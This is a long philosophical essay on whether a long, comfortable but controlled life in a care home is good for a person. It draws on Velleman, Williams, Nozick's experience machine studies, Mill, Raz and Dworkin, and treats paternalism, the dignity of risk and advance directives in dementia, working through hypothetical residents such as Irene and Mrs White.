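People can also enter care through a series of small trades. A woman of 80 lets her daughter handle the bank account, then gives up the car, the upstairs bedroom and finally the stove. Each time she gains some safety and perhaps some months of life. Every trade may be sensible, yet she could end up living as Irene does without ever having compared that life with her old one. She might have refused if someone had offered her the whole exchange at once.

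### Shape and tedium

Velleman's main claim in *Well-Being and Time* is that the order of the years in a life matters, which all these comparisons leave out. He compares two lives with equal amounts of good and bad. One goes from a deprived childhood and a troubled youth to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other starts well and gets worse. Most people think the improving life is better.

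Velleman thinks this is because later events can change the significance of earlier ones, not because later years count for more. If a couple divorce after ten bad years and each is happy with someone else, those years were wasted, but if they mend the marriage, the same years become part of how they came to be happy together.

On this view, a few quiet years in a home could be a good ending, since Velleman's better life also ends in a peaceful retirement. If Irene stays from 80 to 140, though, the ending takes up 43% of her life, and during those years staff make the decisions she might have used to correct an earlier mistake or finish something she had begun. But Galen Strawson, in *Against Narrativity* (2004), argues that some people don't experience life as a story and don't need to. A resident who has always taken each day as it comes might lose little.

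Bernard Williams thought that even an eventful life would go stale if it never ended. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), he discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play who has taken an elixir that has kept her at age 42 for 300 years. She is bored, cold and indifferent to everything, and eventually refuses another dose and dies. Williams thought anyone in her position would face a dilemma. If her character stays the same, everything that could interest her will eventually have happened to her. If her character changes enough for new things to interest her, it is unclear why she should now look forward to that person's future.

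The dilemma applies to Irene only loosely, because she won't live for ever, but another of Williams's ideas fits her better. Some desires depend on the assumption that one will be alive, such as Irene's wish for the singer to come on Thursday if she is going to be here. Other desires, which Williams called categorical, give a person a reason to go on living, such as wanting to finish a translation or see a grandchild grow up. A home can satisfy the first kind every day for sixty years. But even if Irene has no complaint about the past ten years, on Williams's account she has no reason of her own to want another ten if she has no categorical desires left.

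John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that only some pleasures lose their appeal once we have had them. Someone might climb a mountain to prove that she can and never want to do it again, but people return to good food, music, sex and prayer all their lives, provided they leave enough time in between. Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa, in *Immortality without Boredom* (2009), distinguish being bored by a situation from being bored with life, and doubt that an endless life must lead to boredom with life. Most people's characters change a great deal between 20 and 80, yet at 20 they still care what will become of them.

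Fischer's reply supports the case for the home, because a good home could supply most of these repeatable pleasures. But they stay fresh only if the person can leave them alone for a while. Irene can't ask the staff for a few months without Schubert, and the entertainment starts at three whether or not she is in the mood.

### What the experience machine isolates

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate a person's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her head. She could choose her experiences in advance from a large collection. Nozick thought people should refuse to plug in, and gave three reasons. They want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone in a tank is an "indeterminate blob".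 They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

The last reason is no objection to Irene's home, because the singer really is singing, and if Irene believes that one of the aides is fond of her, she may well be right. Somebody who would refuse the machine because the friends in it are fake could consistently move into the home. Nozick's other two reasons come closer to being objections, because Irene doesn't do much either and has few occasions to show what sort of person she is. In one respect she has less control than the machine's user, who selects her own experiences and, in Nozick's original version, comes out every two years to choose the next batch.

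Kraut doubts that a life in the machine is bad because it is an illusion. He imagines a three-year-old who asks for two years of tasting chocolate cake. At five she comes out and asks for two more, because she has never known anything better. Two years of real cake, with no stomach ache, would be just as poor a choice, because her experience would be just as narrow. But Kraut thinks a machine that played Bach's violin sonatas, or let someone take in every word of a novel, would give its user something very valuable, even though she would affect nothing in the world.

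If Kraut is right, a passive life can go well as long as it is rich enough, and a better library might do more for Irene than her own front-door key. But Kraut also thinks that many of the best experiences come from overcoming difficulties and meeting challenges we fear are beyond us. A home that handled every difficulty for its residents would deprive them of these experiences, which a library could not replace.

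### Experiments on the machine

Nozick's prediction looks sound at first. In a 2020 survey of philosophers (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*), about 77% of 1,642 respondents said they would not enter the machine, and 13% said they would. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's case to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 chose reality.

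But people might refuse the machine because they don't want to leave the life they have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call an irrational preference for keeping things as they are "status quo bias". De Brigard (2010) tested for this bias by reversing the thought experiment in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that their life so far had been a simulation and that they could disconnect. Some read that in reality they were in a maximum security prison, and others that they were millionaires in Monaco.

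The reversed case is also biased, because the machine is now the status quo. Weijers therefore asked about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality and must now settle for one of them. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that someone who values reality might still think Boris should give up reality for so much extra pleasure, and rewrote the case so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with a pill.

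| Study | Case | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 79 students | Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A shorter version of Nozick's machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | An experience pill | 53% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Already in the machine; reality is a prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine; reality is wealth in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, 77 students | Boris, happier in the machine | 55% |
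| Rowland, 81 people recruited online | Boris, equally happy in both | 10% |

Although the 87% figure is the most striking, it is the least useful, because almost anybody would rather not be in prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports it without mentioning the prison, so reversing the case seems to explain the result much better than it does. The Monaco result is better evidence, because half the students would turn down a millionaire's life to stay in a simulation, which is hard to explain if contact with reality matters most to them.

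People's reluctance to leave the machine need not be a bias, because they would be leaving everyone they had ever known, and it is reasonable to care about that. Smith made this criticism in 2011, and Weijers accepts that it may explain part of De Brigard's result.

The general pattern has held up in the few repetitions so far, though the samples were small and mostly made up of students. In another of De Brigard's versions, which emphasised that life outside would be unlike anything the students had known, 59% stayed in the machine. Smith asked a more varied group in two countries a similar question that put more stress on having to start again, and 71% stayed. A year before the main experiment, Weijers tried a slightly different Boris case, and 75 of 124 students chose the machine.

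Stevenson (2018) notes in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* that hedonists take such results to show that no widespread intuition favours reality. Rowland's experiment makes this hard to maintain, since 73 of the 81 participants chose reality for Boris when he would lose nothing by it. One objection, raised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Rowland offered no option for people who thought the two lives equally good. But Rowland also asked participants for their reasons, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference.

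A better objection, from the encyclopedia, is that even someone who is almost sure that only pleasure matters should choose reality when doing so means losing no pleasure. Taken together, the results probably show that most people value reality somewhat but will give it up for enough pleasure. Rowland thinks so too, and it would explain why more people chose to stay in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco.

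The pill is closer to Irene's case than the machine is. As the encyclopedia describes it, the pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive, much like the harmless drug that might improve a resident's mood in the afternoons. About half of Hindriks and Douven's participants would take it. This suggests that many people may have objected to the machine because of the tank, the electrodes or losing contact with the real world, and not so much because the pleasure was artificial.

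Status quo bias could distort judgements about care homes in both directions. An 80-year-old may refuse to leave her own flat for a home because the flat is what she is used to, and a woman who has spent thirty years in a home may refuse to leave it for the same reason. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, names risk aversion as a further influence, which would also make both women stay put. So Irene's wish to stay is weaker evidence for the home than it looks, and a visitor's horror at the idea of living there is weaker evidence against it. Following Weijers, one could ask people to advise a stranger who has spent half her adult life in a flat and half in a home, though they would still need to know who her friends are and where they live.

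### Judging lives that nobody has lived

A single extreme case can refute a general claim. McTaggart's conclusion depends on the claim that enough time makes up for any drop in quality. If the Century of Ecstasy is better than the Drab Eternity, that claim is false, even though nobody will ever face the choice. Crisp similarly defends strange examples as a good way to check whether a philosophical view is right.

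However, the refutation is only as good as the judgement behind it. *Trading Quality for Quantity* (Knapp, 2007) observes that the most compelling cases against transitivity rely on judgements about incredibly long lives. Few people can picture 77,000 years in a warm bath. Someone who rejects the oyster's life with equal confidence at 77,000 years and at 77 million may have grasped that no amount of mild pleasure could be enough, or may not be registering the difference in length.

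People also change details of the cases as they read. Weijers found that about a third of the students who refused the machine gave reasons that ignored the instructions, such as a worry that it would not work properly. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested whether philosophical training prevents such mistakes and found evidence that it does not. Among those who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of other people had ignored part of the story or added to it. People who have visited a short-staffed nursing home may likewise find it hard not to picture that home when they imagine Irene's.

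Asking people about a future for everyone creates other problems. Inglis (2021) described a world in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces pure pleasure, and asked people at a Chinese university whether this was a good future to aim for. Only 5.3% said yes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them may have been answering a moral question about what humanity ought to do, and others may have imagined the machine as boring or disgusting despite its description. The result is evidence against constant bliss for all as an ideal, but it is weak evidence about whether such a life would be bad for the person living it.

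Even a reliable judgment about the oyster would not settle Irene's case. Someone can believe that no amount of muzak and potatoes is as good as a century of ecstasy and still prefer sixty years of friends, music and fixed bath days to ten years in the flat. The extreme cases don't show how many extra years would make up for losing the flat. Smaller changes to Irene's own case would be more informative, because people can imagine them and each one alters a single thing. For example, she might have thirty years in the flat instead of ten, the home might give her a key, or her last friend there might have died.

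## Arguments about autonomy and imposing comfort

It can be wrong to force a life on someone even if that life would be good for her. The arguments about when force is justified are easier to follow with a more ordinary case than Irene's. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Maitland, 2012) takes one from Collopy, about Mrs White, an 83-year-old widow who broke her hip a year ago when she fell on the pavement. After hospital and a short stay in rehabilitation, she went back to her one-bedroom flat. An aide now helps her for 15 hours a week, and a nurse visits once a month.

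Mrs White's flat is cluttered with old furniture, piles of newspapers and boxes of her late husband's books, and her two cats' dishes lie about the floor. She has one fan for the summer. The neighbourhood is no longer very safe, but about once a week she walks to the grocery at the end of the block. Otherwise she sits at the window and strokes the cats. The nurse suggests more hours of help and mentions assisted living, but Mrs White refuses both. She likes her privacy and intends to stay in the flat for the rest of her life.

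Assisted living might well be cooler, cleaner and safer, and nobody doubts that she understands this. The question is whether anyone has the right to make her move there.

### Mill and the unsafe bridge

Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that other people may advise an adult, and even press advice on her that she doesn't want, but may compel her only to protect somebody else. He thinks she cares more than almost anyone about how her life goes, and knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than others do. Outsiders have to rely on general rules, such as "nobody should live alone after breaking a hip", which may be false, or true in general but wrong for her. The argument he considers strongest is that when the public interferes in purely personal matters, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. People easily mistake their own distaste for concern. Mrs White's aide,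 for example, is frustrated that she won't part with her "junk", and might sincerely describe that frustration as a worry about safety.

Mill would let a passer-by seize a man who is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think. Mrs White's flat is like the risky bridge, because she might fall tomorrow or live there safely for ten years, and only she can judge whether the cats and the privacy are worth the risk.

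Some of what happens in the flat involves other people. The aide suspects that a nephew is taking her money, and stopping him would protect her from theft rather than from her own choice. If the newspapers were stacked against the cooker, the neighbours could reasonably object to the fire risk. Mill would permit action in both cases, but neither is a reason to move her.

Mill's claim about knowledge is only half right here. Mrs White knows what the flat means to her, but the nurse probably knows more about second hip fractures. The claim is weaker still in Irene's home, where after forty years the staff might predict better than she could which film or doctor would suit her. Mill has other arguments that don't depend on this claim. He thought that a person's way of arranging her life is best because it is her own, even if someone else could design one that is better in itself. He also thought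 people should sometimes do for themselves what officials would do better, because the practice strengthens their judgement, and Irene gets no such practice however well the staff choose.

### Soft, hard and coercive paternalism

Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, proposes three conditions for an act to be paternalistic: it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it does so without her consent, and the person interfering acts only because he thinks it will benefit her. The nurse's suggestion meets neither of the first two conditions, because Mrs White can say no. If the nurse falsely told her, for her own sake, that the landlord was about to evict her, the lie would meet all three.

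The philosopher Joel Feinberg, who developed Mill's position in the 1980s, defended what he called soft paternalism. On this view, other people may step in when someone isn't acting fully voluntarily, to inform her or find out whether she understands, but they must respect any voluntary choice she then makes. A soft paternalist could delay Mrs White's discharge from hospital for a day to check that she knew the danger of another fall. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes permissible to stop her from leaving even if she fully understands the danger.

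Soft and hard paternalism can be hard to tell apart in practice. Maitland observes that clinicians most often question an old patient's ability to decide when she disagrees with their advice. Collopy warned that they may mistake odd habits for mental illness and physical frailty for a failing mind. If a hospital tests this ability only in patients who refuse its recommendations, its soft paternalism will work much like hard paternalism. Real loss of mental capacity raises separate problems, but Mrs White has not lost hers.

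Dworkin also distinguishes weak from strong paternalism. A weak paternalist interferes only with a person's means, and only when those means are likely to defeat her ends. A strong paternalist also overrides ends that he considers mistaken. If Mrs White's overriding aim is to stay out of institutions, a weak paternalist might insist on clearing a path through the newspapers, because another broken hip could put her in one. He couldn't move her to assisted living, because that would defeat her aim. A strong paternalist could move her if he thought that no sensible person would value privacy so highly.

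Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler prefer to "nudge" people, which means changing how a choice is presented without removing any option. The agency could book Mrs White ten extra hours of help a week and leave her free to cancel them. Status quo bias would lead many people to keep the hours. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which telling people about a default did not weaken its effect, so the agency could probably be open about the default.

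Sarah Conly thinks nudges are often too weak. In *Against Autonomy* (2012), she argues that people reason so badly about risk and the future that their choices deserve less deference than liberals give them. She would let the state ban cigarettes, not just print warnings on the packet. But she mainly wants to override people's choice of means, not their goals. A coercive measure has to serve people's own long-term goals, it has to work, its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, and no measure with fewer drawbacks should work as well. Her argument gives Mrs White's carers little help, because Mrs White's long-term goal is to stay in her flat and moving her would fail the first condition.

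Conly's argument might do more to support Irene's home if it is applied to one rule at a time. Locking away her chequebook could protect her from fraud, fixed bedtimes could improve her sleep, and a ban on using the stairs could prevent a broken hip. Each rule might pass all four of Conly's tests. Conly does count people's distress at being controlled against a rule, but the combined loss from many rules could be far worse than any single rule suggests.

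In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) distinguishes two liberal replies to paternalists. The first is that permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run. The second is that people have a right of autonomy, which paternalism violates even when it turns out well. By stipulation, Irene's home makes few mistakes, so the first reply has little force there. The case against forcing her into it depends on whether people have such a right, or on whether autonomy is itself part of a good life. If autonomy is part of a good life, any assessment of the benefits of coercion has to count more than falls, pain and years of life.

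### The man in the pit

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treated autonomy as part of a good life for people in modern societies. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists his three conditions for autonomy: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means freedom from coercion and manipulation.

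Raz illustrated the second condition with two people who do not meet it and so cannot lead autonomous lives (Polanowska-Sygulska, 2025, *Wokół wybranych wątków filozofii moralnej Josepha Raza. Część II*). The Man in the Pit is trapped for life with his basic needs met. He still has choices, such as where to scratch himself, but all of them are trivial and short-term. The Hounded Woman shares a desert island with a fierce animal that hunts her. Her choices are momentous, but she has to spend all her strength and intelligence on staying alive.

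Choosing between two puddings is as trivial as choosing where to scratch, because it is over in ten minutes and affects nothing afterwards. Raz thought people need options that let them use, throughout their lives, the capacities they have an innate drive to use: moving about, stimulating the senses, engaging imagination and affection, and occupying the mind. They must also be free to leave any of these undeveloped. The man in the pit fails this test badly. Irene may pass most of it, since she can make friends, read and walk in the garden.

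Wall thinks in *Autonomy and Options* that the test is too easy to pass. An Old Order Amish community offers its members all these activities, yet he doesn't think it gives them enough options for autonomy. He also considers an approach that distinguishes choosing from a dinner menu from making the basic choices in a life, such as a person's work, politics, intimate relationships and company. By this standard Irene is much closer to the man in the pit, and having forty puddings to choose from instead of two would not change that.

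Wall finds this approach incomplete too, because people also need the particular options they have built their lives around. A man who has organised his life around a family farm may lack adequate options once the farm is gone, even if many other jobs are available. Mrs White's cats may be such an option. A home that offered her politics, friendships and a choice of six outings, but no pets, could still leave her unable to live in her own way.

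Suppose the staff knew Irene so well that they always arranged exactly what she would have chosen. Wall, borrowing an idea from Sen, says someone in this position has a kind of freedom without control. Her life fits her values, but she doesn't shape it, and if she changed her mind she would depend on the staff to notice. Wall thinks such a life lacks something even if it satisfies the person living it. A desire theorist need not agree, since Irene gets everything she wants. People who would accept Irene's home and people who wouldn't probably disagree most deeply about whether control matters when it would make no difference to the outcome.

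The Hounded Woman, though, warns against assuming that a person is more autonomous in her own flat. If washing, cooking and getting to the toilet took all of Mrs White's energy, she would have little left for anything she cared about, and a care home that did these things for her might give her more control over her days. Collopy made a similar point about old people who define independence as staying out of a nursing home and then struggle on with very few options. Mrs White still gets to the shop and has time for her cats, so she isn't yet in that position.

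### Autonomy in everyday dependence

These arguments are mostly about large decisions and who has the right to make them. Agich thinks this focus, which comes from politics and law, suits long-term care badly because it draws attention to dramatic conflicts and away from ordinary dealings between residents and staff. A right to non-interference protects people who can look after themselves, so it does little for a resident who can't get out of bed without help.

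Agich calls moving to assisted living a nodal decision, one with clear alternatives to weigh. Interstitial decisions, such as when to eat, which chair to sit in, and whether the cat may sleep on the bed, fill the rest of life, and people often experience them as habits. Agich finds "actual autonomy" mainly in these everyday decisions. People are autonomous in this sense when their daily lives reflect who they are and what they value, even if they never stop to deliberate and even if someone else does the physical work.

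On this account, a pudding can matter more than it seems. If Irene has eaten rice pudding every Sunday since she was six, getting it is some evidence that the staff know her. A new resident who picks a room from two brochures has made a large decision, but it may express nothing about her. Counting the options each resident has would not show this difference.

But a home could respect all of Irene's habits and still make every important decision for her. It might serve her usual pudding on Sundays but never tell her how much money she has. Agich's account doesn't justify such a home, because he offers it as a complement to the liberal commitment to self-determination, not as a replacement for it. He also designed it for people whose illnesses have limited what they can do alone, and Irene depends on others for a different reason.

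Care workers seem to use more than one idea of autonomy. *The principle of respect for autonomy* (2001) presented nursing home caregivers with four interpretations and found that they valued different ones in different circumstances, with no significant difference between doctors and nurses. This suggests that self-determination alone doesn't capture how they think about good care, but it doesn't show that residents would agree with them.

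Feminist philosophers have developed a broader account called relational autonomy, in which people acquire and exercise autonomy through their relationships. Mrs White may reach a better decision after talking to a nurse she trusts, and she can carry it out only because an aide comes to help. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that Raz's own account is deeply relational too. Care ethicists such as Carol Gilligan and Joan Tronto start from the fact that everyone depends on others at some time, and ask what good care requires. Tronto's answer includes responsiveness, which means paying attention to how the person receiving care reacts to it.

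Both approaches consider people whom the usual account of a patient's rights leaves out. The ethicist John Arras imagined an old woman who insists on going home and assumes that her daughter, a single mother with a full-time job whose own life also matters, will be available whenever she needs her. Harry Moody proposed "negotiated consent", in which everyone affected has a say and nobody, including the patient, can simply overrule the rest.

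Maitland gives the example of Mrs Moran, who is 88, has heart failure and wants to return to the upstairs flat where she has lived for over 25 years. Her six children worry about the stairs, and a son offers to buy her a flat across the street in a building with a lift, but she turns it down. They agree that she will go home, wear an alarm button and go downstairs only when one of her children is with her.

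Maitland presents this as a success, and it may be one. However, Mrs Moran agreed reluctantly, in a meeting with people she loved and relied on, and she gave up going out alone. The vocabulary of relationships can hide this kind of pressure. A controlling son can describe his wishes as part of the family's needs, and a home can describe its rules as care. The theory can also mislead outsiders into deciding that a woman's relationships are too oppressive for her choices to count. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* raises this worry about Western judgements of Islamist women, and says the West has wildly exaggerated their oppression.

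Relational accounts seem more useful for working out how to support a decision than for settling who should make it. Mrs Moran can't require her children to visit every day, because that is a decision about their lives. They can tell her that they won't, and she might then choose differently. But as long as she is lucid, their worry alone doesn't give them the right to keep her off the stairs.

### The dignity of risk

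The phrase "dignity of risk" comes from *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (Perske, 1972), whose title uses the standard term of the time for people with intellectual disabilities. Robert Perske ran an Omaha association for children with these disabilities and had travelled to Sweden and Denmark to see how people lived there. He thought American institutions had found clever ways to remove nearly all risk from residents' work, buildings and love lives.

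In Stockholm he found youth clubs whose disabled members had to learn to travel alone to the clubroom in the city centre before they could join fully. On a trip to an amusement park, the leaders might arrange to be "called away" and leave the members to manage. In Örebro, fifteen deaf men and adolescents with intellectual disabilities worked at heavy lathes. They couldn't hear when a machine was about to break, so the foreman taught them to watch for it. Some of the new residences had spiral staircases on which a careless person could be killed.

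Perske concluded from such cases that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety". He argued that people need some risk in order to develop, that they need practice because the world outside is not safe, and that overprotection affects how others see them. When a ten-year-old boy wandered away from an institution in freezing weather, two teenage residents had to wait for permission to join the search, and then found him. The staff realised only afterwards how much help 75 other teenagers there could have given.

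He defended only a "fair and prudent share" of risk, suited to what people could do. His evidence is thin. He describes places he visited, where people whom institutions had thought helpless could do far more than expected, but he gives no figures on how many of them got hurt.

His arguments also don't all apply to old age. Mrs White has managed in a risky world for 83 years and doesn't need to practise, so the argument about growth gives her little reason to keep her cluttered floor. The argument about respect does apply, because carers who remove every hazard from her flat without asking would be treating her as someone who can't judge what is worth a risk. The argument about growth does apply to Irene, who is 80 but may live to 140, because it is early for her to stop learning how to cope with things.

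Carers still have to decide which risks are reasonable. Collopy thought safety was a poor guide by itself. He argued that carers should estimate the likely harm from solid evidence, rather than from the worst case they can imagine, and weigh it against the person's other goals. He also wanted safety to include psychological safety. Mrs White may feel secure among her own furniture but unsafe in a spotless room. *Dignity of Risk* (2011), a post on a health care ethics blog, applies Perske's idea to the much graver cases of patients with chronic depression who are chronically suicidal. Staff discussed with these patients and their families what they wanted from life and how much risk they could tolerate. Sometimes living with a recognised risk seemed better than making its removal the main goal.

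### Free choice, force and choices that can't be undone

Whether Irene's home wrongs her depends on how she got there and whether she can leave. Suppose she moved in at 80, knew the rules, and can leave with a month's notice. She consented, so nobody has treated her paternalistically, and she might reasonably want never to deal with her finances again. Wall would say that she chose her life autonomously but is not leading an autonomous life, since she no longer makes her own decisions as she goes along. If autonomy is good for her, she has given up something valuable, but people do that all the time, and that alone is no reason to stop her.

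If Irene's son had instead moved her into the home against her will while she was fully lucid, Mill and Feinberg would both have condemned the move, and Conly's first test would probably have ruled it out. Even if Irene later came to love the home, that would not amount to consent.

Many real cases fall between these two. For example, nobody forces a woman into a care home, but the council has cut her home help and she can't manage the stairs. Wall thinks that natural obstacles can limit autonomy as seriously as other people's interference does, so the lack of intent makes little difference to her options. Her interest in staying at home doesn't automatically oblige others to make it possible, because sixty hours of help a week might cost too much. Wall argues that people should then admit they are putting something else ahead of her autonomy, rather than pretend she has enough options.

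The hardest case is a free choice that Irene can't take back, such as signing a contract at 80 to stay in the home for the rest of her life, whatever she may later say. In *On Liberty*, Mill agrees with the law that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void. He argues that freedom can't require that a person "should be free not to be free". He says other people should normally respect a man's choice because it is evidence that the result is desirable, or at least bearable, to him. Once the man has sold himself, he can't leave, so his staying is no longer evidence of this.

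The reasoning about slavery also applies to Irene's home, though the home is not slavery. If she can leave, each year she stays is some evidence that the home suits her. Otherwise, the only evidence is the signature she gave before she had ever spent a winter there. Mill thought the reasoning applied well beyond slavery. He doubted that any contract, except those about money, should be impossible to withdraw from, and he cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time.

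Mill himself can look paternalistic here, because he overrides a voluntary choice partly to protect the chooser's future freedom. A defender can reply that the law would only refuse to enforce the contract. Irene could still choose to stay until she died, but she couldn't authorise the staff to hold her there when she wanted to leave.

She might have a good reason to want that. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would overpower his judgement, and Irene might know that she makes rash decisions every January. People also direct their lives through binding commitments, as Wall points out about marriage. But her January moods would justify a waiting period of perhaps two months, not sixty years. Feinberg's view supports a similar distinction, since he holds that the graver and more permanent the possible harm, the surer others should be that a choice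 is fully voluntary. Few choices are graver than signing away sixty years, and Irene at 80 can know very little about what she will want at 120.

A resident who still has the right to leave can also become unable to use it. At 110, Irene may have sold her flat decades ago, outlived everyone who would have taken her in, and forgotten how to pay a bill. For staying to remain a real choice, the home would have to help her keep enough money for a deposit, let her manage some of it, and perhaps arrange for her to live somewhere else for a month each year.

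## Dementia and the conflict between past values and present contentment

Mrs White could turn down assisted living because she understood the choice. Many people in care homes could not make such a decision alone. In 2022, 41.1% of American nursing home residents had a diagnosis of dementia, according to the CDC's statistics page *Alzheimer Disease*. In England, around 70% of care home residents aged 65 and over have dementia, according to *What we think about social care*, from the charity Alzheimer's Society. The English figure comes from modelling and may include people without a diagnosis, so the real difference between the two countries may be smaller. Dementia is also a major reason for moving into a care home. *A snapshot of Italian nursing homes for people with dementia* cites research in which dementia made a move to a nursing home three to five times as likely.

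Dementia can change what people care about as well as what they remember. Someone who dreaded care homes all her life may be happy in one because she has forgotten the dread. Suppose this happens to Mrs White. At 83 she writes, "I never want to live in a home, even if I get dementia." At 88 she has dementia and often doesn't know what year it is. After a fall she spends six weeks in a care home, and she likes it. She sings, eats well and sits every afternoon with another resident, Joan. She never mentions her flat. Her niece has the legal power to decide for her, and there is enough money for carers in the flat day and night. Should the niece take her back to the flat?

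The orthodox legal view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes it, is that whoever decides for a patient should first follow her advance directive, meaning the instructions she left while competent. If she left none, they should try to reconstruct what she would have chosen. They should decide by her best interests only if they know too little about her to do that. Courts developed this ranking for patients who had permanently lost consciousness, whereas Mrs White still has wishes that could conflict with her earlier ones.

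### Margo and the two kinds of interest

Philosophers usually discuss this conflict through the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student. She painted the same picture every day and seemed to read her mystery novel in random order. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* points out that Firlik omits the early stages of her illness, when she may have been confused and frightened.

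The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism) made Margo famous in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He asked readers to imagine that, while fully competent, she had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed Alzheimer's. *The Importance of Being Important* (2009) describes her dementia as now serious and permanent, so someone must decide whether to follow the directive. Dworkin thought they should, however cheerful she was.

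Dworkin's argument depends on a distinction between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests are in having good experiences and avoiding bad ones, such as boredom. Critical interests are in having what one values become a reality, whether or not one is there to enjoy it. A woman who loved dolls as a child gains nothing from a doll now if she no longer enjoys them. But a sailor may care that his wooden boat survives, and it makes sense to look after it for his sake even when he is dead. Dworkin thought Margo's wish to avoid a demented old age was like the sailor's wish. In his view, it is still her wish even though she has forgotten it, and it matters more than her pleasure in painting.

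In an earlier essay, *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) had already argued that autonomy is valuable because it lets people shape their lives by their own character and convictions. A person who cares about that will also care how her life ends. Dworkin also considered the idea, close to one of Mill's, that we should respect people's choices because they know their own interests best. That can't be the whole reason, since we also let people do things they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking. If it were, a directive would carry little weight, because people judge badly what they will want in circumstances they have never met.

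An obvious objection is that people are free to change their minds. Dworkin responds with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document telling doctors not to give him a blood transfusion, even if he later begs for one. Dworkin thinks that if the man begs while lucid, doctors should give him the blood. But suppose the accident that made him need blood has also deranged him, and he would be appalled to learn of the transfusion once he recovered. Dworkin thinks giving it would violate his autonomy, because he was no longer in charge of his life when he asked.

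The deranged man will recover and have to live with what the doctors did, whereas Margo won't. Dworkin thought this made no difference. A lucid man might beg for blood in a moment of weakness and be equally appalled the next day, yet doctors should still give it to him, so later regret can't decide the matter. Dworkin admitted that his conclusion was austere. It means that a patient's right to autonomy can require doctors to refuse treatment he is pleading for. But Dworkin allowed that doctors might have other reasons, such as humanity, to treat him anyway.

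On this view the niece has a strong reason to take Mrs White back to the flat. The note counts as a decision about Mrs White's present circumstances because it mentions dementia. If she had only told the nurse that she meant to stay in the flat for life, her remark would be only evidence of what is good for her. Dworkin thought most people with dementia had made no such decision. Mrs White's preference for the care home would not settle the question even if she could now explain it. He accepted that a patient may understand a choice between living at home and living in an institution and still be unable to organise a life around her values.

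The sailor's boat can survive without him, but it is less clear that going back to the flat would give Mrs White the privacy she wanted, because she would now have carers in the next room all night.

### Dresser: the person in front of us

Rebecca Dresser, an American law professor, argued in 1986 that people who make decisions for a patient can affect only the patient's present and future. It may be sad that some of the patient's old interests went unfulfilled, but nothing done now can change that. Dworkin's sailor example is a reply to this argument. Dresser also drew on theories of personal identity that imply that someone whose memory and personality have changed completely is no longer the same person. If so, the Mrs White who wrote the note had no more authority over the woman in the home than a stranger would.

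Dworkin accepted that his case would largely fail if identity did not survive dementia. But few families could believe that identity is lost. If it were, the woman singing with Joan would have no claim on Mrs White's savings and would not be the niece's aunt. In 2002 Jeff McMahan proposed a weaker view, in which the same individual survives but has less reason to care about her distant past or future self as the psychological links between them weaken. That would reduce the note's authority.

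Dresser (2018) makes another argument that needs no theory of identity. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* cites research on "affective forecasting", people's predictions of how they will feel. People often overestimate how much an illness or injury will reduce their well-being, and many adapt to new disabilities better than they expected. Some people want American law to follow the Netherlands and let doctors give lethal drugs to patients who asked in advance to receive them if dementia made them unable to live at home. Under such a law, someone who forecast wrongly could lose years that she would have enjoyed.

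How far this argument undermines Mrs White's note depends on what she meant. If she meant "I would be miserable in a home", she made a prediction that has turned out to be false. If she meant "that is not how I want to live, even if I enjoy it", her afternoons with Joan don't show that she was wrong. Many people who write such a sentence probably mean some of each, and hardly anyone asks them to clarify.

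In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser concludes that people should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. The same reasoning would leave Mrs White in the home. But if she had signed a paper agreeing to go into care and now stood at the door every evening in tears, it would favour taking her out.

### Jaworska: what the person still values

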